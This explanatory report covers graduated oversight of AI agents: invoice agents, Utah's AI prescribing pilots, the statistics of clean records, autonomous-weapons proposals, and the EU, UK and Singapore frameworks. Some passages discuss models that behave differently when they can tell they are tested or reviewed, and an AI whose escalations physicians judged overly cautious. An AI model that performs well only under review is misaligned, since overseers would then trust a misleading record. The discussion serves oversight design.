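The classifier is less useful for ordinary mistakes. It checks for actions that are destructive, insecure or unauthorised, and a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount is none of these. A company that wanted software to approve its invoices would have to build a different check that compared each payment with the invoice and the purchase order.

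### Attention for the four invoice systems

The four invoice systems need different forms of attention, partly because their errors are easier or harder for a person to keep looking for.

| System | Before a payment goes out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered payer | No approval for domestic invoices; a person handles foreign ones | Random sample of domestic payments |
| Scattered payer | A person approves each payment above about $1,667 | Alerts for duplicate payments; random sample of smaller ones |
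| Clustered preparer | The clerk concentrates on foreign invoices, which also get a second review | Small random sample of domestic payments |
| Scattered preparer | The clerk checks every draft against the original invoice | Study of past errors to look for a pattern |

For the clustered payer, sampling mainly helps the company notice changes in the error rate. Only two of the agent's 950 domestic payments are wrong, so a sample of 50 will usually contain no errors. If a model update raised the domestic error rate to 5%, the sample would have a 92% chance of containing at least one error. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 39%, and the company might need several samples to notice.

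A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour would work poorly for the scattered payer, because the agent's harmless runs would set off too many alarms. Alerts should depend on the payment itself, for example whether its invoice number has already been paid, and should hold the payment where possible.

Staying alert is easiest for the clerk who checks the clustered preparer, whose errors are concentrated in foreign invoices. About one in three of those invoices is wrong, so the clerk finds errors often enough to have a reason to keep looking. The clerk can check domestic invoices more quickly, but the company should not count on those checks to catch many errors.

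The scattered preparer's drafts are harder for its clerk to check, because the clerk sees 49 correct drafts for every wrong one and can't tell where the next error will be. The agent could flag the drafts it is unsure about, but the company should first test on old invoices whether those are the ones it gets wrong. To measure how many errors the clerk catches, the company could also add a few deliberately wrong drafts, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and have software stop those payments if the clerk releases them. If the clerk catches 80% of errors, a second reviewer would cost more than they save, but if that rate fell below about two-thirds, they would save more than they cost.

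## Loosening and tightening oversight as evidence accumulates

The longer a company uses an agent, the more it learns about it. If the agent does well under close review, the company will want to review it less, and has to decide how good a record justifies that. A few hundred clean results are good evidence about everyday mistakes but weak evidence about rare disasters, so the record required depends heavily on the stakes.

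### Earned autonomy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, recommends "graduated autonomy", in which people relax an agent's approval requirements once it has shown that it is reliable, so its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should base each relaxation on data about the agent's performance instead of fixing its level of autonomy in advance.

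Overseers then use an agent's measured predictability to decide how much autonomy to grant it. Adding an approval step lowers the agent's autonomy level, which makes the step seem unnecessary. This approach avoids that loop because only the agent's record can justify removing the step.

An agent's record can justify autonomy for one kind of work and not for another. Suppose people check every payment the clustered payer makes during a trial, and it makes its usual two errors on 950 domestic invoices and 18 errors on 50 foreign ones. The company can be 95% confident that the error rate on domestic invoices is below about 0.66%. When an error costs $5,000, a $30 review becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 0.67%, so the evidence narrowly justifies letting the agent pay domestic invoices without review. Its foreign payments still need review.

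### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah authorised a staged trial of this kind for Nolla Health's app, which treats mild acne in adults. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, an initial prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Nolla says this is the first time a US state regulator has authorised an AI to issue initial prescriptions.

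The AI may prescribe only a short list of low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the AI may not order oral hormones or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also refuse or refer certain patients, including anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. Utah calls these rules "hard stops".

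| Stage | Patients and minimum length | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients; four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Up to 500 patients; eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

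To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, no hard stops missed by the AI, and written approval from the state. If Nolla falls short of a benchmark, it stays at its current stage.

Stage 2 should give the best evidence, because the AI acts without correction while a physician still sees every case within about a week. That delay is acceptable for acne creams, since a week on the wrong cream usually does little harm, but not for a drug that could kill someone the same day.

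### What a clean record proves

A run of *n* independent cases without an error gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which approximates the formula given earlier for error-free records.

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate is probably below | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
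| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Practically zero |

An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not treat its first 500 patients without seriously harming any of them. If 100,000 people then used it, it would seriously harm about 100. Because 500 patients are too few to rule out that rate of harm, Nolla's pilot is defensible mainly because the permitted treatments are unlikely to do serious harm.

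The right value of *n* is often smaller than the number of patients. An AI can miss the hard stop for pregnancy only when a pregnant patient uses it. If five of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the AI caught all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers.) Waiting for more pregnant patients would be slow and risky. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failure is most likely or most severe. Nolla could run thousands of invented pregnant patients through the app before launch, although this would not show how often real patients leave a pregnancy out of the questionnaire.

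The benchmark of 95% agreement with physicians over the first 100 cases is reasonably good at keeping out mediocre systems, since an AI that would agree only 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of meeting it. But every disagreement counts the same. Five disagreements could all be harmless choices between similar creams, or could include a prescription that should never have been issued, so Utah is right to count missed hard stops separately and to allow none.

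The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent, but failures in real records often cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. However, its monthly figures varied more than independent events would, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no improvement. Cruise and Pony AI still showed real improvement. A regulator who loosened oversight because of Waymo's trend might have been responding to chance.

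Some harm also takes longer to appear than some trials last. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to another pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, partly because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. A stage that can end after four weeks would not reveal this, no matter how many patients took part.

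Once Nolla reaches stage 3, its evidence will accumulate more slowly. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them contains a serious error that nobody reports, it will take ten months on average to find the first such error by checking a 10% sample. Patients will report some errors much sooner, so the sample matters mostly for the mistakes they can't recognise.

### Why a record may not carry over

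An agent's good record applies only to the version that produced it, so frequent updates limit how much any record can prove. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and the company replaces its model every four months. No version ever handles more than 4,000 invoices, so even a perfect record can't show that its error rate is below about 0.075%. The company can gather some of the missing evidence by running each new version on old invoices, which might take an afternoon. These tests catch calculation errors well but won't show how the new version behaves when it can move money.

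If an agent retains what it learns, its record can go out of date even when nobody has updated the agent. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Shanghai AI Lab in which particular incidents stored in such an agent's memory made its behaviour less safe.

**New kinds of work.** The pilot that the licensing board objected to uses Doctronic's AI, which can renew prescriptions for 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. Under the original rule, full physician review would have ended after 250 prescriptions in total, even if nearly all of them were for blood pressure. Utah now requires 250 for each group of drugs. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have had 25 cases, and 25 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 11%. With 250 error-free cases, the limit is 1.2%.

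The stricter rule takes much longer to satisfy. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests it received between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). At that pace, if there were ten equally busy groups and only completed requests counted, Doctronic would need more than three years to advance them all, and Utah limits pilots to three years. In practice, common drugs would advance first and rare ones might never leave full review, which seems right because there would be little evidence about them.

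When a person reviews an agent's work, their corrections may make the agent's record look better than it is. The scattered preparer's clerk stops 16 of its 20 errors, so the company's bank statements show only four bad payments. If the company relied on those statements and let the agent work without the clerk, it would get five times as many bad payments as it expected. It should instead score the agent's drafts before the clerk corrects them.

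Utah's agreement benchmark compares what the AI proposed with what the physicians decided. The absence of adverse events in stage 1 is weaker evidence of how the AI would perform without review, since two physicians will have stopped the prescriptions they thought dangerous. Even the agreement rate could be too high if the physicians see the AI's recommendation first and tend to go along with it.

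A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The Singapore Consensus lists this awareness among the tendencies that now make safety testing hard in practice, and calls for evaluations that still work when a model recognises them and may hide what it can do.

An agent on probation is in much the same position if it can tell which of its actions people will review. Its good record would then show only how it behaves under review, and the company is about to review it less. This is a bigger concern for general-purpose agents than for an app that can only prescribe acne creams. A company can reduce the problem by waiting until the agent has finished its runs before choosing which to review, and by leaving the agent's instructions and surroundings unchanged when it cuts back on reviews. If the error rate in randomly chosen runs rises after a promotion, the earlier record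 was misleading, whatever the reason.

### When to tighten oversight

Some events should bring back full review at once. In Utah, the company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* also asks applicants how they would return to an earlier phase if their performance indicators got worse.

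A gradual decline is harder to act on because no single case stands out. The company should therefore choose a threshold for restoring full review before it sees the results. Suppose reviewers check 100 cases a month and normally agree with the agent 97% of the time. If the company restores full review whenever reviewers disagree with the agent in eight or more cases, it will do so needlessly about once every eight years. If agreement drops to 90%, the rule has a 79% chance of detecting the decline in the first month. With only 20 cases a month, no threshold would do nearly as well on both counts, so cutting the sample to save money also makes the company slower to notice a decline.

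The company should also tighten oversight when the evidence no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new model, a new tool or an unfamiliar kind of invoice is enough reason. A fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch is also enough, even though the agent is no worse.

A company can tighten oversight of only part of an agent's work. If the clustered payer began to misread one supplier's new invoice format, the company could send only that supplier's invoices to a person. The response can also vary in strength. Pan and colleagues recommend responses that grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action or isolating the whole system.

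Oversight should usually tighten faster than it loosens. An unnecessary return to full review wastes some of the reviewers' time, but a late one can do much more harm. A single serious error also raises the number of cases needed to support a 0.1% limit on the rate of such errors from 3,000 to about 4,700. Fixing the fault that caused the error creates a new version of the agent, so at least part of the record has to start again.

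Returning to full review is possible only if the reviewers are still available. At stage 3, physicians may be checking only a tenth of the AI's prescriptions, so returning to full review after a serious incident could suddenly multiply their work by ten. A company that has dismissed its reviewers would have to stop the agent or, more temptingly, find reasons to keep it running without full review.

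### Who decides

The company that runs an agent usually has the most to gain from loosening its oversight. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month, and in stage 1 it needs two physicians for every prescription, so it almost certainly loses money on each patient until the state lets it move to the next stage.

Doctronic's early results depend on who scores them. In the first five months, its own physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one physician found 97% of the renewals appropriate. The second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the score. The AI would fail a 95% benchmark like Nolla's on the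 first figure and pass on the second. There may be good medical reasons for a second opinion, but someone should decide which figure counts before the trial begins. Utah has started an independent review of the results.

The physicians also judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and a founder of Doctronic said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but it would also bring in more revenue and change the system that received the 91%.

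In Utah, an applicant may propose its own benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the profession have to approve them. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the office's contract with Nolla, requires every party to sign any change to the safety protocol. It also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, which gives the company its own reason not to advance too early.

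The state is not a neutral judge either, because fostering innovation is one of the AI office's three stated aims. The licensing board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it was live, and 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension, as the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges. The board has the medical expertise to judge the risks, but it also represents a profession whose work the AI would take over. The AI office now discusses proposals with a working group from the board before approving them, which at least lets people with different interests see the evidence.

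A company can separate the roles in a similar way. The finance department may run the invoice agent and benefit from its savings, but someone accountable for the losses should approve each promotion. The agent's own reports should not be the main evidence. The Singapore Consensus recommends that continuous monitoring run independently of the agent. People will also be tempted to game any score that decides a promotion.

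### Limits that no record can lift

An agent's track record is most useful for deciding how often to review actions whose worst outcome is affordable. After 500 clean payments, an agent's error rate is probably below 0.6%. If an error costs $5,000, the expected loss is at most $30 a payment, about the cost of a review. If the agent could empty an account holding $10 million, the expected loss with the same record could be up to $60,000 a payment. Lowering that to $30 would take a million clean payments, or about 83 years at 1,000 invoices a month.

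No company can wait that long, so it should cap what the agent can pay from the first day and keep the cap however well the agent does. It can then use the agent's record to decide how many payments below the cap need a reviewer. Dayos sets the same kind of fixed limit by banning its IT agent from changing live systems.

Utah's limits are less permanent. The state has so far excluded controlled substances, emergency care and patients in unstable condition from every prescribing pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, but adds that "nothing is excluded forever". In the refill pilots, only a physician may write a new prescription. The state kept that limit for Doctronic but let Nolla's AI write new prescriptions under a separate agreement that covers far fewer treatments.

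The case against permanent limits is that they also block benefits and prevent anyone from collecting evidence about the banned actions. If Utah had banned all new prescriptions by AI, people who can't get a dermatologist appointment would have kept waiting, and the state would have learned nothing about whether an AI could safely help them.

This is a good reason to review the limits periodically, but a long run of successes is the wrong reason to lift one that guards against a rare catastrophe. A change in what the action can do is a much better reason. If the company's bank began to hold large payments for a day and let staff cancel them, an agent that tried to empty the account would no longer cause a permanent loss, as long as someone checked the held payments. The company could test whether the hold worked without waiting for a million payments to go through.

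## How laws and official frameworks use the two criteria

Lawmakers have to write rules for systems they have never seen, and those rules may stay in force for years, whereas a company can test its own invoice agent and change its rules the next morning. Official definitions of AI often mention autonomy. Unpredictability is less common as a legal test, and the clearest example of its use is a proposal to ban some autonomous weapons.

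### Which weapons to ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from December 2025, defines these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape or movement, for example, and it strikes if the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

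The definition counts only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets, even if it contains no AI, but not a drone that navigates by itself and strikes a target chosen by a person. This avoids the problem the Defense Science Board found with assigning one level of autonomy to a whole aircraft. The definition also leaves out software that recommends targets to a commander, although a commander who approves each recommendation within seconds may add little judgement.

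The ICRC's proposed rules would cover all autonomous weapons but would not ban a weapon for autonomy alone. They would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, meaning that the user cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what effects they will have, and those designed or used to target people. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

The case against unpredictable weapons rests on existing law, which already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The ICRC compares using a weapon with unforeseeable output to "blind firing". It expects the ban to cover many weapons that use machine learning, along with some swarms. A weapon that keeps learning after launch is a particular concern because what the commander knew about it may no longer be true when it strikes.

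Users of autonomous weapons are always somewhat unsure of the effects, because they don't choose the exact target, time or place. The ICRC therefore asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so two governments could get the same test results for the same weapon and disagree about whether the ban applied.

The ban on targeting people does not depend on how predictable the weapon is. A sentry gun that shot everyone who crossed a line would be highly predictable. But a soldier may surrender or be wounded after the gun is switched on, and the law would then protect that soldier. The ICRC doubts that a stored profile can capture such changes, and it objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. Better sensors might weaken the legal objection, but they would not affect the ethical one.

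The ICRC would let the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A bridge that an army is using would not qualify. The ICRC also wants limits on how long a weapon is active, over what area and for how many strikes, and would allow its use only where no civilians are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Otherwise, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or disable itself.

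Most of these limits make a weapon's effects easier to foresee without reducing its autonomy. When activating a weapon, a commander has to judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful. Suppose a civilian ship has a 1% chance of entering a patch of sea in any given hour. A weapon active for one hour has a 1% chance of encountering one, while a weapon active for three days has a chance of about 52%. The weapon is the same in both cases, but the commander can be much more confident about the shorter mission.

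### Landmines and defensive guns

Landmines show why a predictable mechanism is not enough. A pressure mine works the same way every time, so it would score very well for consistency, but the soldiers who lay it cannot know who will step on it or when. The victim could be an enemy soldier next week or a child ten years later. The ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because no person decides on each explosion.

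The rapid-firing guns that defend warships against missiles are far more complicated than mines, but their effects are usually easier to foresee. They respond to a narrow class of fast-moving objects, generally where there are no civilians, and an operator watches them and can cancel an attack. Both weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, so autonomy alone does not distinguish them.

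The mine would be highly predictable under the World Economic Forum's definition, which equates predictability with repeatability, but not under the ICRC's, which includes the weapon's effects in the circumstances of use. Under the ICRC's definition, a crew could also make a defensive gun unpredictable by using it above a crowded city, without changing its software. War also makes any weapon less reliable than it was in testing, since the enemy will try to hack it or deceive its sensors.

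Supervision is a weaker safeguard when a weapon acts faster than its operator can. The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse its user from taking precautions. If a feasible alternative would leave time to stop an attack on civilians, the law may require the user to choose it.

The history of mines also helps explain why the ICRC wants bans as well as restrictions. In 1980, states agreed to restrict mines, and in 1996 they added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could remain active. By 1997, most states had concluded that these rules were not enough for mines triggered by people, and they banned those entirely while still allowing mines designed for vehicles.

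This precedent supports a stricter rule for weapons that target people, but it gives less reason to expect that states would obey one. The ICRC acknowledges that some military powers have been unwilling to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential enemies do. Its most successful examples, the bans on certain exploding bullets and on blinding lasers, concerned weapons that nobody had yet used in battle, whereas armies already use autonomous weapons.

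### Where the treaty talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's expert group, defined the weapons much as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does. The draft specified that a weapon could count as autonomous even if a person had set its target parameters. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken the definition, because all the later provisions depend on it. The group agreed on possible elements of an international instrument on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

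The next step was a conference in Geneva in November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the conference to start negotiating a treaty, with a draft due in 2027. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

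The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether to make it binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward, given the consensus rule.

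The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST. Turkey accepted the experts' text in September but said that its references to human control and judgement created no new legal standards. It also said these references should not require constant, direct human control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript.

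Russia's argument about existing law is partly right. The Red Cross derives most of its proposals from that law and thinks a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the same limits. But governments disagree about what the law requires. Turkey's statement shows that a country can accept a text about human control while denying that it adds any obligation. This is a good argument for more specific rules.

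The argument about defence is harder to answer, because a state that gave up a useful weapon might face an enemy that kept it. This objection has little force for supervised guns that shoot down missiles, because the proposed restrictions would still allow them. It has more force for offensive swarms, which a state might want to use in the situations where their behaviour is hardest to predict.

### Oversight that depends on the use

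The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after launch can still qualify. The definition helps separate AI from ordinary software, but an email filter and an agent that runs a whole department could both meet it.

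The strictness of the Act's rules depends mainly on what people use a system for. The Act bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and classes other uses as high-risk, including choosing job applicants and assessing people for credit. Paying a company's suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so the oversight requirements for high-risk systems would not apply to any of the four invoice systems, however autonomous or erratic they were. A program that ranked job applicants would be covered even if a recruiter made every final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile people.

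Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must, as appropriate, be able to understand its limitations, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people from a distance by features such as their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

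Unpredictability can affect risk, the first of the three criteria in Article 14, though it is not a criterion itself. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and an agent whose errors nobody can anticipate may be more likely to cause harm. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act therefore treats unpredictability mostly as a fault for developers to reduce, and autonomy as a reason for more oversight.

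This division is sensible, but it gives no way to weigh one criterion against the other. For example, one hiring agent might reject applicants without review and make mistakes only on foreign qualifications, while another makes scattered mistakes that a recruiter is supposed to catch. Article 14 requires both developers to provide suitable oversight but does not specify which agent needs more.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

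The Act has no separate category for agents. A general office agent may fall outside the high-risk class until a company starts using it to screen job applicants. The company can then acquire the legal duties of a developer, even if the agent's software does not change. This illustrates Gardhouse and colleagues' objection that agents do not fit neatly into fixed risk tiers. The Act's rules for the models on which agents run address autonomy more directly. The European Commission considers a general-purpose model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, among other factors, when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

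### Who answers for a decision

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper setting out proposed policy, also defined AI by its autonomy and ability to adapt, and explained why each matters. Adaptivity can make a system's results hard to explain, because the system learns patterns that people cannot easily see and may draw inferences its programmers never envisaged. Autonomy can make it hard to say who is responsible, because the system may make decisions that no one specifically intended or controlled. Together, the two traits can make outputs hard to explain, predict or control.

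On this account, autonomy would matter even if an agent's behaviour were easy to predict. The white paper gives the example of a medical triage system that recommends the wrong treatment, possibly directly to the patient. It may be unclear who is liable, and the patient may struggle to get compensation. If a hospital knew from its tests that the system gives bad advice to one patient in 500, that would help it plan, but would not settle whether the hospital or the software company should pay. Someone has to assign responsibility for a highly autonomous system before it makes a mistake, whatever its record.

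The white paper's idea of autonomy was too broad for grading oversight. It counted an image generator as autonomous because the user does not supervise it while it produces a picture, even though such a program may be unable to do anything else. The UK government wanted existing regulators to judge each use rather than grade oversight by autonomy. It gave the example of software that finds superficial scratches on machinery, which can be fairly low-risk even in critical infrastructure. It also wanted regulators to weigh what would be lost by not using AI where it could help.

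The white paper set out five principles, including safety and accountability, for regulators to apply without a new law. The government expected to add a legal duty for regulators to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed this was unnecessary, but it lost office in July 2024 without introducing one. The Labour government that replaced it announced plans to regulate the developers of the most powerful models by law, instead of relying only on regulators to judge each use.

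### Autonomy as a cause of errors

Singapore's framework for agents, unlike the EU's law, is voluntary guidance for organisations. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, an organisation should consider how likely harm is and how severe it would be, using separate factors for each.

| Factors that affect how likely harm is | Factors that affect how severe it would be |
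|---|---|
| The agent's autonomy | How much error the work can tolerate |
| The complexity of the task | Access to sensitive data |
| Exposure to external systems | Access to external systems |
| Whether an outside company supplies or operates the agent | The range of actions, including whether the agent can change data |
| The complexity of the whole system | Whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions |

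IMDA counts autonomy towards the likelihood of harm because a more autonomous agent can be more unpredictable. It compares an agent that follows a set procedure with one that uses its own judgement to choose every step. It makes similar arguments about complex tasks and complex systems. Unpredictability explains why three of the five factors make harm more likely, but organisations do not rate it directly.

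An initial assessment based on these factors would give the clustered payer and the scattered payer the same result, since they differ only in where their errors fall. The company could find that difference through the testing and continuous monitoring that IMDA also recommends. The factors are therefore most useful for an agent with no record yet.

IMDA counts human involvement as part of autonomy, but human involvement reduces harm differently from a fixed procedure. A procedure can prevent an agent from making some mistakes, while a clerk who checks the agent's work may stop a mistake from taking effect but does not change how often the agent makes one. An organisation that records only that an agent has "low autonomy" cannot tell which of these it is relying on, and it needs to know because they fail for different reasons.

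Several predictable agents can also produce an unpredictable system. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each might follow its own rule perfectly, but together they could promise customers money and then refuse to pay it. Testing the agents individually would not reveal the problem. IMDA added system complexity to the risk factors in version 1.5, which gives organisations a reason to look for such conflicts.

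IMDA has also applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram and that launched with few security controls. It advises organisations not to use OpenClaw unmodified for sensitive data or financial transactions, and not to leave it unsupervised for long periods. It also advises them to set OpenClaw's autonomy according to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is. The stakes determine how much autonomy to allow, as in Dayos's tiers for IT requests, whereas the Singapore Consensus stresses the agent's record.

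IMDA takes its distinction between autonomy and the action space from the World Economic Forum's 2025 report, which classifies predictability separately from both. A company using the report's classification can therefore describe an agent as both highly autonomous and highly predictable, like the Copenhagen Metro. IMDA's table, by contrast, lists high autonomy as a factor that makes harm more likely.

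The Forum gives predictability a smaller role in governing agents than in classifying them, using low predictability mainly as a reason for human approval. Its definition of predictability covers only repeatability, so an agent that made the same wrong payment every month could avoid that approval unless the company had already classed the payments as high-risk.

### What a regulator could check

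The frameworks differ most in what they ban and in who would check that people follow the rules.

| Framework | What triggers coverage | What sets the intensity | What it would ban | How someone could verify compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | A weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Fixed limits on targets, time, area, scale and civilian presence, plus supervision | Unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people | Each state's legal reviews; evidence from actual strikes |
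| EU AI Act | The legal definition of AI, then a high-risk use | Risk, autonomy and context | Certain practices, such as some social scoring | Technical documents, logs and assessments before sale |
| UK government white paper (2023) | Autonomy and adaptivity | Regulators' judgement of each use | Nothing new | Existing regulators' powers |
| IMDA framework | An organisation chooses to apply it to its agents | Likelihood and severity of harm | Nothing | The organisation's tests, logs and audits |
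| World Economic Forum report (2025) | An organisation chooses to apply it to its agents | Autonomy, authority and complexity | Nothing | The organisation's own evaluations |

Autonomy is easier to check than unpredictability, at least in design documents. An inspector can read there whether a person has to choose a weapon's target, or whether a recruiter can overrule a hiring agent. But a supervised weapon may differ from an unsupervised one only in a software setting, so a government could show inspectors the supervised version and use the unsupervised one in a war.

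Checking how unpredictable a system is requires testing it in realistic conditions, and the people with enough access to do that usually work for its owner. Under the laws of war, many states must review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The ICRC says that reviewers can do this only if they can predict how the weapon will behave, and that they must repeat the review if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. These requirements are demanding, but each government applies them to its own weapons. Other governments would probably have to trust the results, since few armies would hand over their targeting software. The ICRC accepts that legal reviews cannot replace international limits.

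Some of the proposed limits would be easier for outsiders to check. If a weapon struck a house in a city, other governments could see that the target was not a radar or a warship. They might still be unable to prove that the weapon had chosen the target, because the government responsible could claim that a person had chosen it, and the wreckage might not show otherwise.

The EU has a similar problem with access, although its authorities can demand documents that foreign governments could not demand. For most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, developers assess their own systems before selling them. An authority that investigates later can compare the developer's claims with the system's logs. This would help the authority check whether the system performed consistently, but the logs alone might not show whether the person overseeing the system was paying attention.

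IMDA suggests that organisations track how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to it. Regulators could ask for the same figures, but they would also need to know how many planted test errors reviewers caught, because a low override rate alone does not show that reviewers are still checking the agent's work.
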